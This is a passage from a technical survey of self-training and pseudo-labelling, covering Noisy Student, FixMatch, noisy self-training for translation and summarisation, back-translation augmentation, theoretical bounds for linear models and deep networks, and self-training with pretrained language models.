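The researchers used 1.3 million labelled images from ImageNet and 300 million images from a Google collection, whose labels they ignored. They kept the Google images that a small network classified with confidence above 0.3, took at most 130,000 per class, and duplicated images in classes that had fewer. This balancing counteracts the drift towards common classes that a fixed threshold can cause.

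The first teacher had 66 million weights, and the three successive students had 480 million each. The students reached 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4% accuracy. The same network reached 85.5% when trained on the labels alone, so Noisy Student removed a fifth of the errors. The previous record of 86.4% used 3.5 billion tagged Instagram images. On a set of photographs that are especially difficult for other networks, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 83.7%.

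To isolate the effect of noise, Xie and colleagues removed it step by step for the unlabelled images but kept it for the labelled ones. They used a medium-sized network as both teacher and student and ran one round of self-training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Noisy Student | 83.9 | 85.1 |
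| Without altered images | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Without any noise on unlabelled images | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| With noise on the teacher too | 83.7 | 84.4 |

Without noise, the smaller unlabelled set brought no gain, much as older taggers and parsers had gained nothing from their own output. The larger set brought a gain of 1.1 points with noise and 0.3 without. The researchers attributed the gain without noise to randomness in the order of training. Adding noise to the teacher lowered the score, presumably because it made the teacher's labels worse.

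As in cross-view training, larger networks tended to gain more, even though they can memorise errors more easily. When networks of eight sizes each taught a student of their own size, the smallest student gained 0.8 points and the largest 1.4. Xie and colleagues also recommend a student larger than its teacher, but their results support this only modestly. A student one size larger than the smallest teacher reached 79.5%, compared with 79.2% for the same network trained on labelled data alone and 79.9% when its teacher was its own size.

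Starting the student as a copy of the teacher could limit its accuracy. One such student got stuck at its teacher's accuracy of 86.4%, while a network with the same architecture trained from scratch reached 86.9%.

### FixMatch: a few labels and one network

Noisy Student began with a good teacher, because ImageNet has so many labels. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, tackled the case where there are only a few dozen. One network acts as teacher and student at every update:

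1. Draw 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images, and shift or flip them slightly at random.
2. Compute the usual cross-entropy loss on the labelled images.
3. Predict the class of each unlabelled image. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, take that class as a hard pseudo-label. Otherwise, leave the image out of this update.
4. Distort the image heavily, for example by changing its colours and blanking out a patch, and train the network to predict the pseudo-label from the result.

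The loss on the unlabelled images is

ℓᵤ = (1/μB) Σ_b 1(max q_b ≥ τ) · H(q̂_b, p(y | A(u_b)))

Here μB is the number of unlabelled images in the batch, q_b is the prediction for the slightly altered version of image u_b, and q̂_b is the hard label taken from that prediction. A(u_b) is the distorted version of the image, H is the cross-entropy, and 1(…) equals one if the prediction passes the threshold τ and zero otherwise. Sohn and colleagues added this loss to the loss on labelled images with equal weight.

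The distortion lets the network learn a lot from confident labels, which are likely to be right. A label of "cat" accepted at 0.97 would push the score by only 0.03 on the same view, but by 0.60 if the probability falls to 0.40 on the distorted copy. FixMatch combines pseudo-labels with consistency regularisation, which penalises a model for changing its prediction when the input changes slightly.

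Few predictions pass the threshold early in training, so the unlabelled loss starts small and grows by itself, whereas Lee had to raise the weight of that loss on a fixed schedule. The table compares percentage error rates for FixMatch and for pseudo-labels without the distortion, all run with the same code.

| Data | Labels | Pseudo-labels alone | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | not tested | 13.81 |
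| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 49.78 | 5.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 16.09 | 4.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 57.38 | 28.29 |
| House numbers | 250 | 20.21 | 2.48 |

A second way of choosing the distortions lowered the error with 40 labels to 11.39%. The best method that Oliver and colleagues tested had an error of 13.13% with a hundred times as many labels.

When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortion with the slight one, accuracy with 250 labels peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, barely above chance for ten classes. The confidence threshold was still in place, so the threshold alone did not prevent the feedback. Training diverged early when they instead applied the heavy distortion to the images that the network labels.

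FixMatch remained sensitive to its first labels. With one labelled image per class, its accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%, depending largely on which ten images the researchers drew. Median accuracy was 78% when the images were typical of their classes, but accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing, when they were the least typical.

### Translation with and without noise

Translation is a harder test of self-training because a weak translator gets few whole sentences right, so most of its pseudo-labels contain errors. In *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, He, Gu and colleagues (2019) asked whether training on such labels would severely harm the model.

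The researchers used 100,000 English–German sentence pairs as labelled data and another 3.8 million English sentences as unlabelled data. Both sets came from the same collection, which favours self-training. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language systems, translated all the unlabelled sentences, with no confidence threshold. A student then trained on these translations alone before fine-tuning on the real pairs. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences match a human translation.

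The model trained on real pairs scored 15.6. One round of self-training raised this to 17.9, and three rounds brought the total gain to about 3 points. Even before fine-tuning, the student scored 16.8, higher than its teacher. Amini and colleagues would expect no gain from labelling the whole pool at once. He and colleagues made a similar argument for translation, that if the student starts as a copy of the teacher and learns from translations sampled from the teacher's probabilities, the average gradient is zero.

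That argument fails for two reasons. First, the teacher chose translations by beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial translations at each step and so favours probable outputs. This sharpens the labels, much as using hard labels does. Second, the student trained with dropout, which the teacher did not use when translating. He et al. varied both beam search and dropout, starting each student as a copy of the teacher.

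| How the teacher chose translations | Dropout | Altered input | After pseudo-labels | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | yes | no | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Random sampling | yes | no | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Beam search | no | no | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Random sampling | no | no | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Beam search | no | yes | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| Beam search | yes | yes | 16.6 | 19.3 |

Beam search added 0.5 points and dropout added 1.2. Without either, the student scored 15.5 after training on the pseudo-labels, almost the same as its starting score, as expected from the argument. Dropout stayed on during fine-tuning in every case. Randomly deleting, masking and shuffling words in the input helped more than dropout did, and using both raised the score by 3.7 points in a single round.

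The next table gives final results with both kinds of noise. For summaries, the score is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human summary. The last column shows back-translation in its original sense, in which a reverse model generates artificial inputs from text in the output language.

| Task | Labelled pairs | Labels only | Noisy self-training | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 100,000 | 15.6 | 21.4 | 20.5 |
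| English–German | 3.9 million | 28.3 | 29.3 | not tested |
| English–Nepali | 560,000 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| News summaries | 100,000 | 30.4 | 34.1 | 32.2 |
| News summaries | 640,000 | 35.8 | 36.6 | 37.3 |
| News summaries | 3.8 million | 37.9 | 38.6 | not tested |

The Nepali result is striking because the teacher was poor. Noisy self-training helped more on sentences first written in English (6.7 to 8.9) than on those first written in Nepali (2.3 to 3.5), which fits its use of English text. In the largest summarisation test, noisy self-training came within 0.1 points of a system pretrained on much more text.

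Selecting confident translations did not help when the student trained on pseudo-labels first and real pairs afterwards. The score was 21.6 with selection and 21.8 without. When the student trained on a mix of the two, selection raised the score from 18.8 to 20.0. Fine-tuning on real pairs last seems to have removed much of the damage that selection is meant to prevent.

Altered inputs worked better with the model's own translations than with human ones. On the 100,000 labelled sentences, pairing altered English with the human translations lowered the final score to 11.3, while pairing it with the model's translations raised the score to 16.0. He and colleagues suggest that the model's output is simpler and therefore easier to learn from altered input.

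### A toy experiment on adding numbers

He and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to add two numbers between 0 and 99, reading and writing them as digits, to see what noise does to a model's errors. They gave it 250 labelled sums and 4,000 unlabelled pairs. For every pair, they measured how much the network's answers varied across that pair and its neighbours (42 + 18 is a neighbour of 41 + 17, for example). A perfect adder would score about 1.2, because neighbouring sums differ slightly.

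| Model | Variation among neighbours | Change when the numbers swap places | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Self-training with dropout | 8.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| With swapped numbers as noise | 7.3 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Noise smoothed the network's answers by pulling each one towards the answers for similar sums. This improved badly wrong answers whose neighbours were nearly correct, but made some good answers worse. Fine-tuning on the true labels then kept more of the benefit than the harm. As with the review that "kept me up all night", the outcome depended on similar examples. The experiment doesn't test smoothing alone, because swapping the numbers also teaches the network that order doesn't matter in addition, which it had not fully learned from the labels.

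### Why text is harder to alter

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small rotation. Text has no equally safe adjustment, because it consists of separate words and changing one can reverse the meaning, as removing "not" from "not bad" does. Back-translation offered a way around this. It paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back, which usually changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

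Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, paraphrased reviews by translating them into French and back, and trained a classifier to make the same prediction for each paraphrase as for the original. They sampled the translations at random because varied paraphrases worked better. With 2,500 labelled Yelp reviews in five classes, the error fell from 50.80% to 41.35%. Replacing words at random instead reduced it to 43.38%, so cruder noise gave most of the gain. For topic classification, where a few keywords matter most, they replaced only uninformative words.

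The method also helped pretrained models. With 20 labelled film reviews, it cut the error of a transformer without pretraining from 43.27% to 25.23% and that of a large BERT model from 11.72% to 4.78%. The same BERT model trained on all 25,000 labels had an error of 4.51%. But the paraphrases bring in outside knowledge, as the reranker did in parsing, because the translation system that produces them has learned from millions of human translations.

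That knowledge is not always worth the extra effort. In translation, He and colleagues found little difference between paraphrasing and randomly altering words. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) reports that random replacement did at least as well on three sets of reviews. On scientific text, back-translation scored 7.5 F-score points lower than training on labels alone, probably because the translation models had never seen such text. Preserving the label is also not all that matters, since *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) cites results in which random swaps and deletions helped more than safer synonym replacements.

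Input noise can also undo part of the gain from self-training. In *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*, Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023) self-trained five pretrained networks on unlabelled tweets. Scores rose for all five, by up to 1.5 points. Adding copies altered by synonym replacement, word swaps or back-translation made the results worse than self-training without those copies. Whether a message is offensive often depends on one word, and an altered copy kept its old label even if that word was lost. The version without altered text still used dropout, so the experiment is evidence against careless changes to the input, not against noise in general.

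### Which practices survive

Recent methods still use FixMatch's pairing of a slightly altered input with a heavily altered one. *SemAlign* (2026) builds on it for image classifiers that must handle unfamiliar domains. *Learning to Label* (2026) applies it to finding described objects in pictures, and alters the descriptions with synonyms, swaps and deletions. *Semantic Consistency Regularization with Large Language Models for Semi-supervised Sentiment Analysis* (Li, Liu and Chen, 2025) combines consistency training with large language models. But progress on the old benchmarks has slowed. In a comparison in *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026), FixMatch classifies 95.74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with 4,000 labels, and the best method, from 2025, reaches 96.88%.

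Noisy Student has lasted best in speech recognition, where *Pseudo2Real* (2025) describes self-training with a teacher and student as widely adopted. Researchers there now also correct the pseudo-labels. *ReHear* (2026) does this in each round with a language model that can process audio. A study of eye images, *Pseudo-Label Foreground Quality Weighting for Domain-Generalized Fundus Image Segmentation* (2026), starts from Noisy Student but gives better pseudo-labels more weight, because a student that learns equally from all of them can reproduce its teacher's errors.

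Back-translation has a weaker record as a general way to alter text. In *SynSym* (2026), adding back-translated examples to the labelled data helped a model identify psychiatric symptoms in one dataset but hurt it in two others, partly because back-translation distorted figurative language. In *Quality over Quantity* (2026), it significantly harmed a Bengali system that works out which phrases refer to the same thing, because the paraphrases changed the word order and labels attached by position ended up on the wrong words.

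Pretrained image models have changed the comparison most. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested FixMatch and three related methods on two such models. Fine-tuning on a few labels per class, without the unlabelled images, often did as well as any of the four. Plain self-training, with pseudo-labels pooled from several pretrained models, then outperformed the existing methods on most tasks.

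## 2020 to 2026: what has been proved for linear models and for deep networks

Abney proved in 2004 that a self-training loop converges, but not that it converges to the right labels. Since 2020, researchers have also proved results about accuracy. One is that a student that can match its teacher exactly gains nothing. The results that show a gain all depend on something that stops the student from just copying the teacher, such as a penalty on large weights, a shortage of data or altered inputs.

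### Students that copy their teachers

Least squares fits a linear model by choosing the weights with the smallest total squared error. If X is a table of unlabelled inputs, with one row per example, and β is the teacher's list of weights, the pseudo-labels are Xβ. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, point out what happens when the student fits these labels by least squares:

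β′ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀXβ = β

With at least as many examples as features, XᵀX normally has an inverse, the matrix and its inverse cancel, and the student is identical to its teacher. Suppose the teacher gives each "excellent" a weight of 2 and each "dull" a weight of −3. A review with one "excellent" gets the pseudo-label 2, and a review with one "dull" gets −3. Only the teacher's own weights reproduce both labels, and adding more reviews labeled by the teacher would not change that.

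Keeping the original labels in the training set doesn't help either. The teacher's weights give the smallest squared error on those labels and zero error on the pseudo-labels, so they also fit the two sets together best.

Classifiers usually train on hard labels with the cross-entropy loss. This moves the student away from the teacher, but not necessarily in a useful direction. As a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains, the student can drive the loss to zero by multiplying all the teacher's scores by a large number. The boundary between the classes lies where the score is zero, and multiplying the scores doesn't move it, so every predicted class stays the same.

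The result means only that the loss doesn't favor a better boundary over the teacher's. Training can still end at a different boundary, because many boundaries may fit the hard labels equally well, and the training procedure determines which one is reached.

### Small steps between domains

Regularisation can move the student's decision boundary away from the teacher's. When the weights cannot grow without limit, the student can become more confident only by placing the boundary far from the examples on both sides.

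Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied self-training on data that change gradually. In one experiment, a network classified photographs of high school seniors by gender. After training on the 2,000 oldest photographs, from 1905 to 1935, it was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on those from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on these later photographs raised accuracy on them to 77%. Self-training through the intervening years in order, with the network labelling each batch and training on it before moving to the next, raised it to 84%.

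For linear models, Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that one such step can do:

L′ ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · L + α* + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n

Here L is the teacher's loss on the old data and L′ is the student's loss on the new data. R is the maximum allowed length of the weight vector, and 1/R is the margin, the intended distance between the boundary and the examples. ρ is the furthest any example moves in one step, and it must be less than the margin. α* is the lowest loss any allowed linear model could reach on the new data. The last term depends on B, the typical size of the inputs, and δ, the probability that the bound fails. It shrinks as n, the number of unlabelled examples, grows.

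Suppose the examples move by half the margin in each step, so that ρR is 0.5 and the multiplier is 4. With unlimited data and perfectly separable classes, a loss of 0.01 could grow to 0.04, 0.16 and then 0.64. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless after a fourth step. Even for a tiny shift, the multiplier is about 2. The researchers also constructed data on which the loss actually grows exponentially, however many unlabelled examples there are.

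If the data do not change, the loss after T rounds of self-training is at most T + 1 times the original. Kumar and colleagues also found a case in which a single round doubles the loss. A linear model can therefore amplify its own errors even without domain shift, a problem people usually attribute to deep networks.

The proof requires a loss function that never exceeds 1 on any example. The more common hinge loss has no such limit, and with it the student can misclassify every example after two steps. In practice the hinge loss tends to work better because it is easier to minimise.

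Kumar and colleagues also tested regularisation and hard labels in experiments. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the last step. The first row comes from a separate set of runs.

| Training | Artificial clusters (logistic regression) | Rotated digits (network) | Portraits (network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Hard labels, no regularisation | 84.6 | 45.8 | 76.5 |
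| Soft labels, regularisation | 90.5 | 44.1 | 80.1 |
| Hard labels, regularisation | 99.3 | 83.8 | 82.6 |

Logistic regression and the networks both did best with hard labels and regularisation together. For the networks, regularisation meant dropout and batch normalisation, so the result agrees with the translation experiments in which dropout supplied part of the gain. More data did not replace regularisation. In another version of the digits task, increasing the number of images from 2,000 to 20,000 only narrowed the gap between the regularised and unregularised networks from 37 points to 32.

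Both the individual examples and the data as a whole have to change gradually. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the slowly rotating digits with a mixture in which more and more digits were already fully rotated, accuracy was only 33.5%, about the same as for self-training directly on the rotated digits. A later paper, *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), defines the same procedure for any family of classifiers, so the method itself is not specific to linear models.

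### When self-training removes a misleading feature

Suppose the labelled reviews mentioning "hardback" happen to be mostly positive, while in the unlabelled pool the word is equally common in good and bad reviews. A classifier trained on the labels will give "hardback" a positive weight and will tend to mistake bad reviews in the pool that contain the word for good ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues, in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020), asked when a linear model would unlearn such a weight by training on its own labels.

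They analysed a version of self-training that updates the pseudo-labels after every small change to the weights, as Lee's method did. The loss on an unlabelled example with score z is exp(−|z|), which falls as the prediction becomes more confident in either direction. The norm of the weight vector is fixed, so the model cannot lower the loss by scaling up its weights.

Suppose the genuine words in a review give it a score of 2, and "hardback" adds 1 if present and subtracts 1 if absent. If the model ignored "hardback", the loss would be exp(−2), or 0.135. With "hardback" included, half of these reviews score 3 and half score 1, so the average loss rises to 0.209. Training therefore reduces the weight on "hardback".

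Now suppose the genuine words give a score of zero. The loss is 1 if the model ignores "hardback" and 0.368 if it uses the word, because the score is then 1 or −1. Training therefore increases the weight on "hardback". Reviews that the model classifies fairly confidently help to remove the misleading feature, and reviews that it scores near zero reinforce it, so the outcome depends on the mixture.

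High average confidence does not guarantee that self-training will stop using an irrelevant word such as "hardback". If most reviews score 10 on their genuine words, including "hardback" raises the loss on each by only about 0.00002, so a single undecided review would outweigh more than 20,000 of them. Chen and colleagues ruled out such cases by assuming that the genuine features form well-separated clusters whose density changes smoothly, so that there are examples at intermediate levels of confidence.

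Under that assumption, they proved that the weight on the misleading feature shrinks towards zero if the first classifier is fairly accurate on the new data and does not rely too much on that feature. The number of training steps grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, but the guarantee requires sixteen times as many unlabelled examples to halve the remaining weight. In simulations with coloured digits and celebrity photographs, networks with several layers behaved the same way.

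### Removing noise and losing signal

When there are more features than examples, least squares no longer reproduces the teacher. Many sets of weights fit the pseudo-labels perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest norm. This keeps the part of the teacher's weights that the new examples determine and sets the rest to zero. Wu and colleagues worked out how repeating this affects accuracy.

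In their model, true labels with random noise of variance σ² are available only for the first fit, called round 0. Every later round uses new inputs and the previous model's labels. The number of features is 1 + τ times the number of examples. The inputs vary most in one direction, with variance s, and have variance 1 in all the others. The true weights point entirely in the strong direction and have squared length r². The risk, which is the average squared error on new inputs, is then the sum of two terms:

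Rₜ = Bₜ + Vₜ

Bₜ = r²s(1 − (s/(s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹)²

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁/(1 + τ) + τr²s²ᵗ⁺¹/(s + τ)²ᵗ⁺², starting from V₀ = σ²/τ + τr²s/(s + τ)²

Bₜ, the error from lost signal, rises because the true weights shrink by a factor of s/(s + τ) in each round. Vₜ is the error from noise. Each round keeps only a fraction 1/(1 + τ) of it, but also adds a little because the new examples are a random sample.

For example, suppose there are twice as many features as examples (τ = 1), with s = 25, r² = 1 and σ² = 4. Each round then shrinks the signal by only a 26th but halves the inherited noise error.

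| Round | Lost signal | Noise | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |

The risk is lowest after round 3, when self-training has cut it by nearly three quarters. Each later round removes more signal than noise. If the loop continued forever, the weights would shrink to zero and the risk would rise to 25, the risk of predicting zero for every input.

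The gain depends on the signal lying in a strong direction. If s is 1, no direction stands out, and the same formulas give a risk that falls steadily from 4.5 towards 1. That limit is the risk of predicting zero every time, so self-training helps here only by shrinking the model's predictions towards zero. If the noise variance were below 0.5, the risk would rise from the first round.

The same applies to a signal spread over several directions. After round 3, a component with a variance of 25 keeps 85% of its weight, while one with a variance of 2 keeps 20%. Reviews might vary more by genre, such as cookbooks versus thrillers, than by sentiment. If so, this kind of self-training would preserve the information about genre and lose much of the information about sentiment.

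Wu and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the best point to stop self-training from the original labelled data, without a separate validation set. They repeated the self-training loop with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. With moderately noisy initial labels, the test error again fell and then rose. With noisier labels, it kept falling for longer, as in the linear theory. A network's features change during training, and it is still unknown whether this preserves the signal or speeds up its loss.

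### Few large updates or many small ones

Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, studied a linear classifier that separates two round clusters of points, one for each class. Takahashi used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, so Takahashi calls most of the results predictions instead of theorems. The predictions agreed well with simulations.

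The best way to self-train depended on the number of rounds. With only a few rounds, the classifier did best with large updates, a confidence threshold and nearly hard labels. With many rounds, it did best with soft labels and very weak regularisation, so that each student differed only slightly from its teacher, and the threshold made little difference.

Small updates work because the useful changes add up faster than the random errors. If λ is the regularisation strength, the useful change in each round is proportional to λ, while the variance of the random error is proportional to λ². Halving λ and doubling the number of rounds therefore keeps the total useful change about the same but halves the total variance of the error.

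There is a simple formula for the squared-error loss when λ is very small. Let M be the squared cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the cluster centres. It is 1 when the classifier points in the best direction and 0 when it is uninformative. After t rounds,

Mₜ = 1/(1 + (1/M₀ − 1) exp(−λt/h))

The constant h depends on the spread of the clusters, the class balance and the number of unlabelled examples per feature. With classes of equal size, a variance of 0.5625 within each cluster and two new unlabelled examples per feature in every round, h is 0.44. If the first classifier is 63 degrees off and λ is 0.01, about 160 rounds of self-training bring it to within 18 degrees.

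No new labels enter the process, so the improvement must come from the shape of the data. Regularisation shrinks the weights slightly in every direction, but least in the directions where the inputs vary most. In this case the inputs vary most along the line joining the two clusters, so the classifier gradually turns towards that line. As in the analysis by Wu and colleagues, self-training helps because the difference between the classes is also the largest source of variation in the inputs.

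After many rounds, the classifier became almost as accurate as one trained on true labels for all the same data when the classes were equal in size, but it fell well short when they were unequal. The regularisation shrinks the weights but not the bias, a constant added to every score that favours the more common class. Suppose negative reviews are more common, the bias is −0.5, and the words in a typical positive review contribute 1, so its score is 0.5. After enough rounds, the words might contribute only 0.1, which lowers the score to −0.4. The classifier then labels the review negative, even if its weights point in exactly the right direction.

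Takahashi suggested keeping the first classifier's bias fixed throughout and moving gradually from soft to hard labels, which counteracts the shrinking of the weights. Together, these remedies brought the classifier close to the accuracy of supervised training, even when one class made up only a fifth of the data. However, the fixed bias has to be reasonably good, and it may not be when there are very few labels.

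### Expansion and separation

Until 2020, theories of self-training covered mainly linear models. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved a guarantee that also covers deep networks. The guarantee applies to student models that fit the pseudo-labels and give the same prediction for altered versions of an input, as in FixMatch and Noisy Student.

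Two examples are neighbours if altering each of them slightly can produce the same result. The guarantee rests on two assumptions. Expansion means that any small enough group V of examples within a class, together with its neighbours, is at least c times as common as V alone. Separation means that only a small share of examples, μ, have a permitted alteration that turns them into an example of another class.

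Wei and colleagues proved that the best student under their training objective satisfies

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

The teacher must mislabel less than a third of every class. If μ is negligible and the expansion factor c is 5, the multiplier on the teacher's error is 2/4, so a teacher with 10% errors produces a student with at most 5%. If c is 3, the multiplier is 2/2, so the student's error is only guaranteed to be no higher than the teacher's. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only if c exceeds 3.

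A counting argument shows where the bound comes from. Suppose c is 5, the teacher mislabels 10% of a class, and the student always gives neighbours the same label. If the student repeats the teacher's mistake on a group that makes up 4% of the class, it must also mislabel the group's neighbours. The group and its neighbours make up at least 20% of the class, and the teacher mislabels at most half of them. The student would therefore contradict correct pseudo-labels on at least 10% of the class to match wrong ones on 4%, so it fits the pseudo-labels better if it corrects the group.

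The balance changes only when the group is smaller than 2.5% of the class, so the teacher's errors that the student repeats make up at most 2.5% of the class. By a similar argument, the student's new errors make up at most another 2.5%, for a total of at most 5%.

The guarantee is weakest for poor teachers, because the c in the formula cannot exceed one divided by the teacher's error rate in its worst class. If that rate is 30%, c is at most 3.33, and the theorem guarantees the removal of at most a seventh of the errors. Noisy self-training worked for English–Nepali translation with a much worse teacher, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient for a gain but evidently not necessary.

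Stronger alterations give each example more neighbours and so increase c, which may explain why FixMatch needed heavy distortion. But they can also increase μ, which is a particular danger with text. Suppose stronger alterations raise c from 5 to 9 but change the true class of 2% of the examples. For a teacher with 10% errors, the bound worsens from 5% to 7%.

Coherent errors can survive when expansion fails. If the teacher mislabels nearly all the "not bad" reviews, and slight alterations connect them only to one another, the student can repeat the error without contradicting any correct label. According to the Stanford AI Lab's blog post, the theory may fail when a class consists of several groups with few connections between them.

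The assumption is hard to check on real data. Even similar training images are almost never neighbours in this sense, so expansion has to hold for all possible inputs, not just the sample. Wei and colleagues therefore searched among images from a generative network and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. They have no comparable evidence for text. The theorem also concerns the best possible student and does not show that ordinary training finds it.

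### A network with one hidden layer

*How Does Unlabeled Data Improve Generalization in Self-Training?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the training process itself, but for a much simpler network. The student network has one hidden layer and trains on true labels and pseudo-labels together over many rounds. Its inputs follow a normal distribution, and another network of the same form produces the true labels without noise.

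Let N* be the number of labels from which supervised training could recover the true network. The theorem covers cases with between a quarter of N* and N* labels, and a first teacher already close to the truth. With M unlabelled examples and enough rounds, the distance between the student's weights and the true ones is at most

2(1 − w) · (1 + k(1 − w)/√M) times the first teacher's distance

Here k is a constant, and w measures the influence of the true labels in training, which is at most √(N/N*). The part of the bound that depends on unlabelled examples shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. The rest of the bound depends on the labels. When N is 64% of N*, w can be as high as 0.8, and with plenty of unlabelled data the distance falls to about 40% of its starting value. When N is only a quarter of N*, w is at most 0.5, the first factor is 1,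 and no amount of unlabelled data guarantees an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the student converges to the true network when it has nearly N* labels. This doesn't conflict with the result about copying. When labels are too few, training on them alone can get stuck in poor solutions, and adding pseudo-labels smooths the loss near the true weights. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 labels and up to 500,000 unlabeled images, accuracy rose by as much as 7%, and the gains levelled off at about the rate the theory predicts.

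### Does any theorem compare linear models with networks?

None of these papers self-trains a linear model and a deep network on the same data and proves that one gains more. Their separate guarantees cannot show which gains more either, because they rest on different assumptions. For example, the bound that grows exponentially for linear models applies under domain shift, while the guarantee that a network's errors are halved applies to well-connected classes. Linear theory came first mainly because linear models are easier to analyse, which is not evidence that self-training suits them better.

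The theorem of Wei and colleagues comes closest to covering both linear models and deep networks, because its assumptions of expansion and separation concern the data, not the model. With unlimited unlabelled data, the bound does not get worse as a network gets deeper. With limited data, the bound has an extra term that grows with the number of layers and the size of their weights, and shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples increases. This term reflects the difficulty of learning from a sample, not a tendency to reinforce errors.

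The proof also applies more readily to flexible models. It compares the student with the true labelling, which disagrees with the teacher only where the teacher is wrong. A network may be able to represent that labelling, but a linear model often cannot, and then the guarantee no longer follows.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *From Linear to Nonlinear*. They train a linear model on true labels and then train a two-layer network on the linear model's labels. This shows what a network can learn from labels that contain a linear model's errors, although it is not strictly self-training because the student is a different kind of model.

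Each input contains easy signals, hard signals or both. A hard signal can appear with a plus or a minus sign, and both indicate the same class. In a linear model, a weight that is right for one sign is wrong for the other, so the model does no better than chance on inputs without an easy signal. The network can use a separate unit for each sign. It learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds of signal, because the linear teacher labels these inputs correctly using the easy ones. Similarly, a sentiment classifier could learn that "unputdownable" is positive from reviews that also contain "excellent".

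Oh and colleagues proved that, with plenty of data, the network can reach almost zero test error while its predictions still differ from many of its teacher's wrong labels. No linear student could do this, whatever labels it received. But in their experiments, training until the network fitted every pseudo-label raised its test error almost to the teacher's level. With less data, but not too little, the network could fit all the labels and still predict well.

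In these results, a network's extra flexibility lets the student learn something its teacher could not, but later also lets it memorise the teacher's mistakes. Self-training proper may help less, because the student shares its teacher's limitations.

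## 2019 to 2026: pretrained language models with few labels or a change of domain

From about 2019, most NLP systems started from a network pretrained on a large amount of raw text. Self-training helps such a network only if it adds something that pretraining did not. It often does, but the gain tends to shrink as pretraining improves, and some methods fail completely when there are very few labels.

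### Two ways to use the same text

Someone with 1,000 labelled reviews and 100,000 unlabelled ones can self-train on the unlabelled reviews. The alternative is task-adaptive pretraining, which Gururangan and colleagues proposed in 2020. It continues the network's original pretraining on the reviews themselves before fine-tuning on the labels. With a network such as BERT, this means hiding about 15% of the words and training the network to guess them from the rest. The loss is

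L = −Σ log p(hidden word | remaining words)

The target is always the word that the reviewer wrote, so there are no wrong labels to reinforce. But the objective doesn't include the task, so the network learns how people write reviews without being shown which ones are positive.

*Task-adaptive Pre-training and Self-training are Complementary for Natural Language Understanding* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2021) compared the two methods on six tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase detection and finding names. The researchers kept 1% of the labels, between about 140 and 1,050 examples, and treated the rest of the data as unlabelled. The teacher model gave every unlabelled example a soft label, with no confidence threshold, for up to three rounds. With the smaller version of BERT and nine runs per task, self-training raised the average score by 1.5 points and task-adaptive pretraining by 2.2.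 Task-adaptive pretraining followed by self-training raised it by 3.6, almost the sum of the separate gains.

The standard deviation over runs was between 0.4 and 2.1 points, so a 1-point gain on a single task could be due to chance. But self-training helped on all six tasks with both sizes of BERT. The larger version, with about three times as many weights, gained 1.6 points on average, so there is no sign that its own errors harmed it more than the smaller one.

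Li and colleagues also tested why combining task-adaptive pretraining with self-training works, using sentences from film reviews. With 67 labels, ordinary fine-tuning reached 72.0% accuracy, self-training 74.1% and task-adaptive pretraining 84.5%. A student that started from the task-adapted network but learned from the labels of a teacher without this pretraining reached 75.4%. When the teacher had the pretraining too, the student reached 85.7%. The better starting point therefore added 1.3 points and the better pseudo-labels 10.3. With ten times as many labels, the two gains were 0.4 and 0.6 points, because the weaker teacher was then nearly as accurate as the stronger one.

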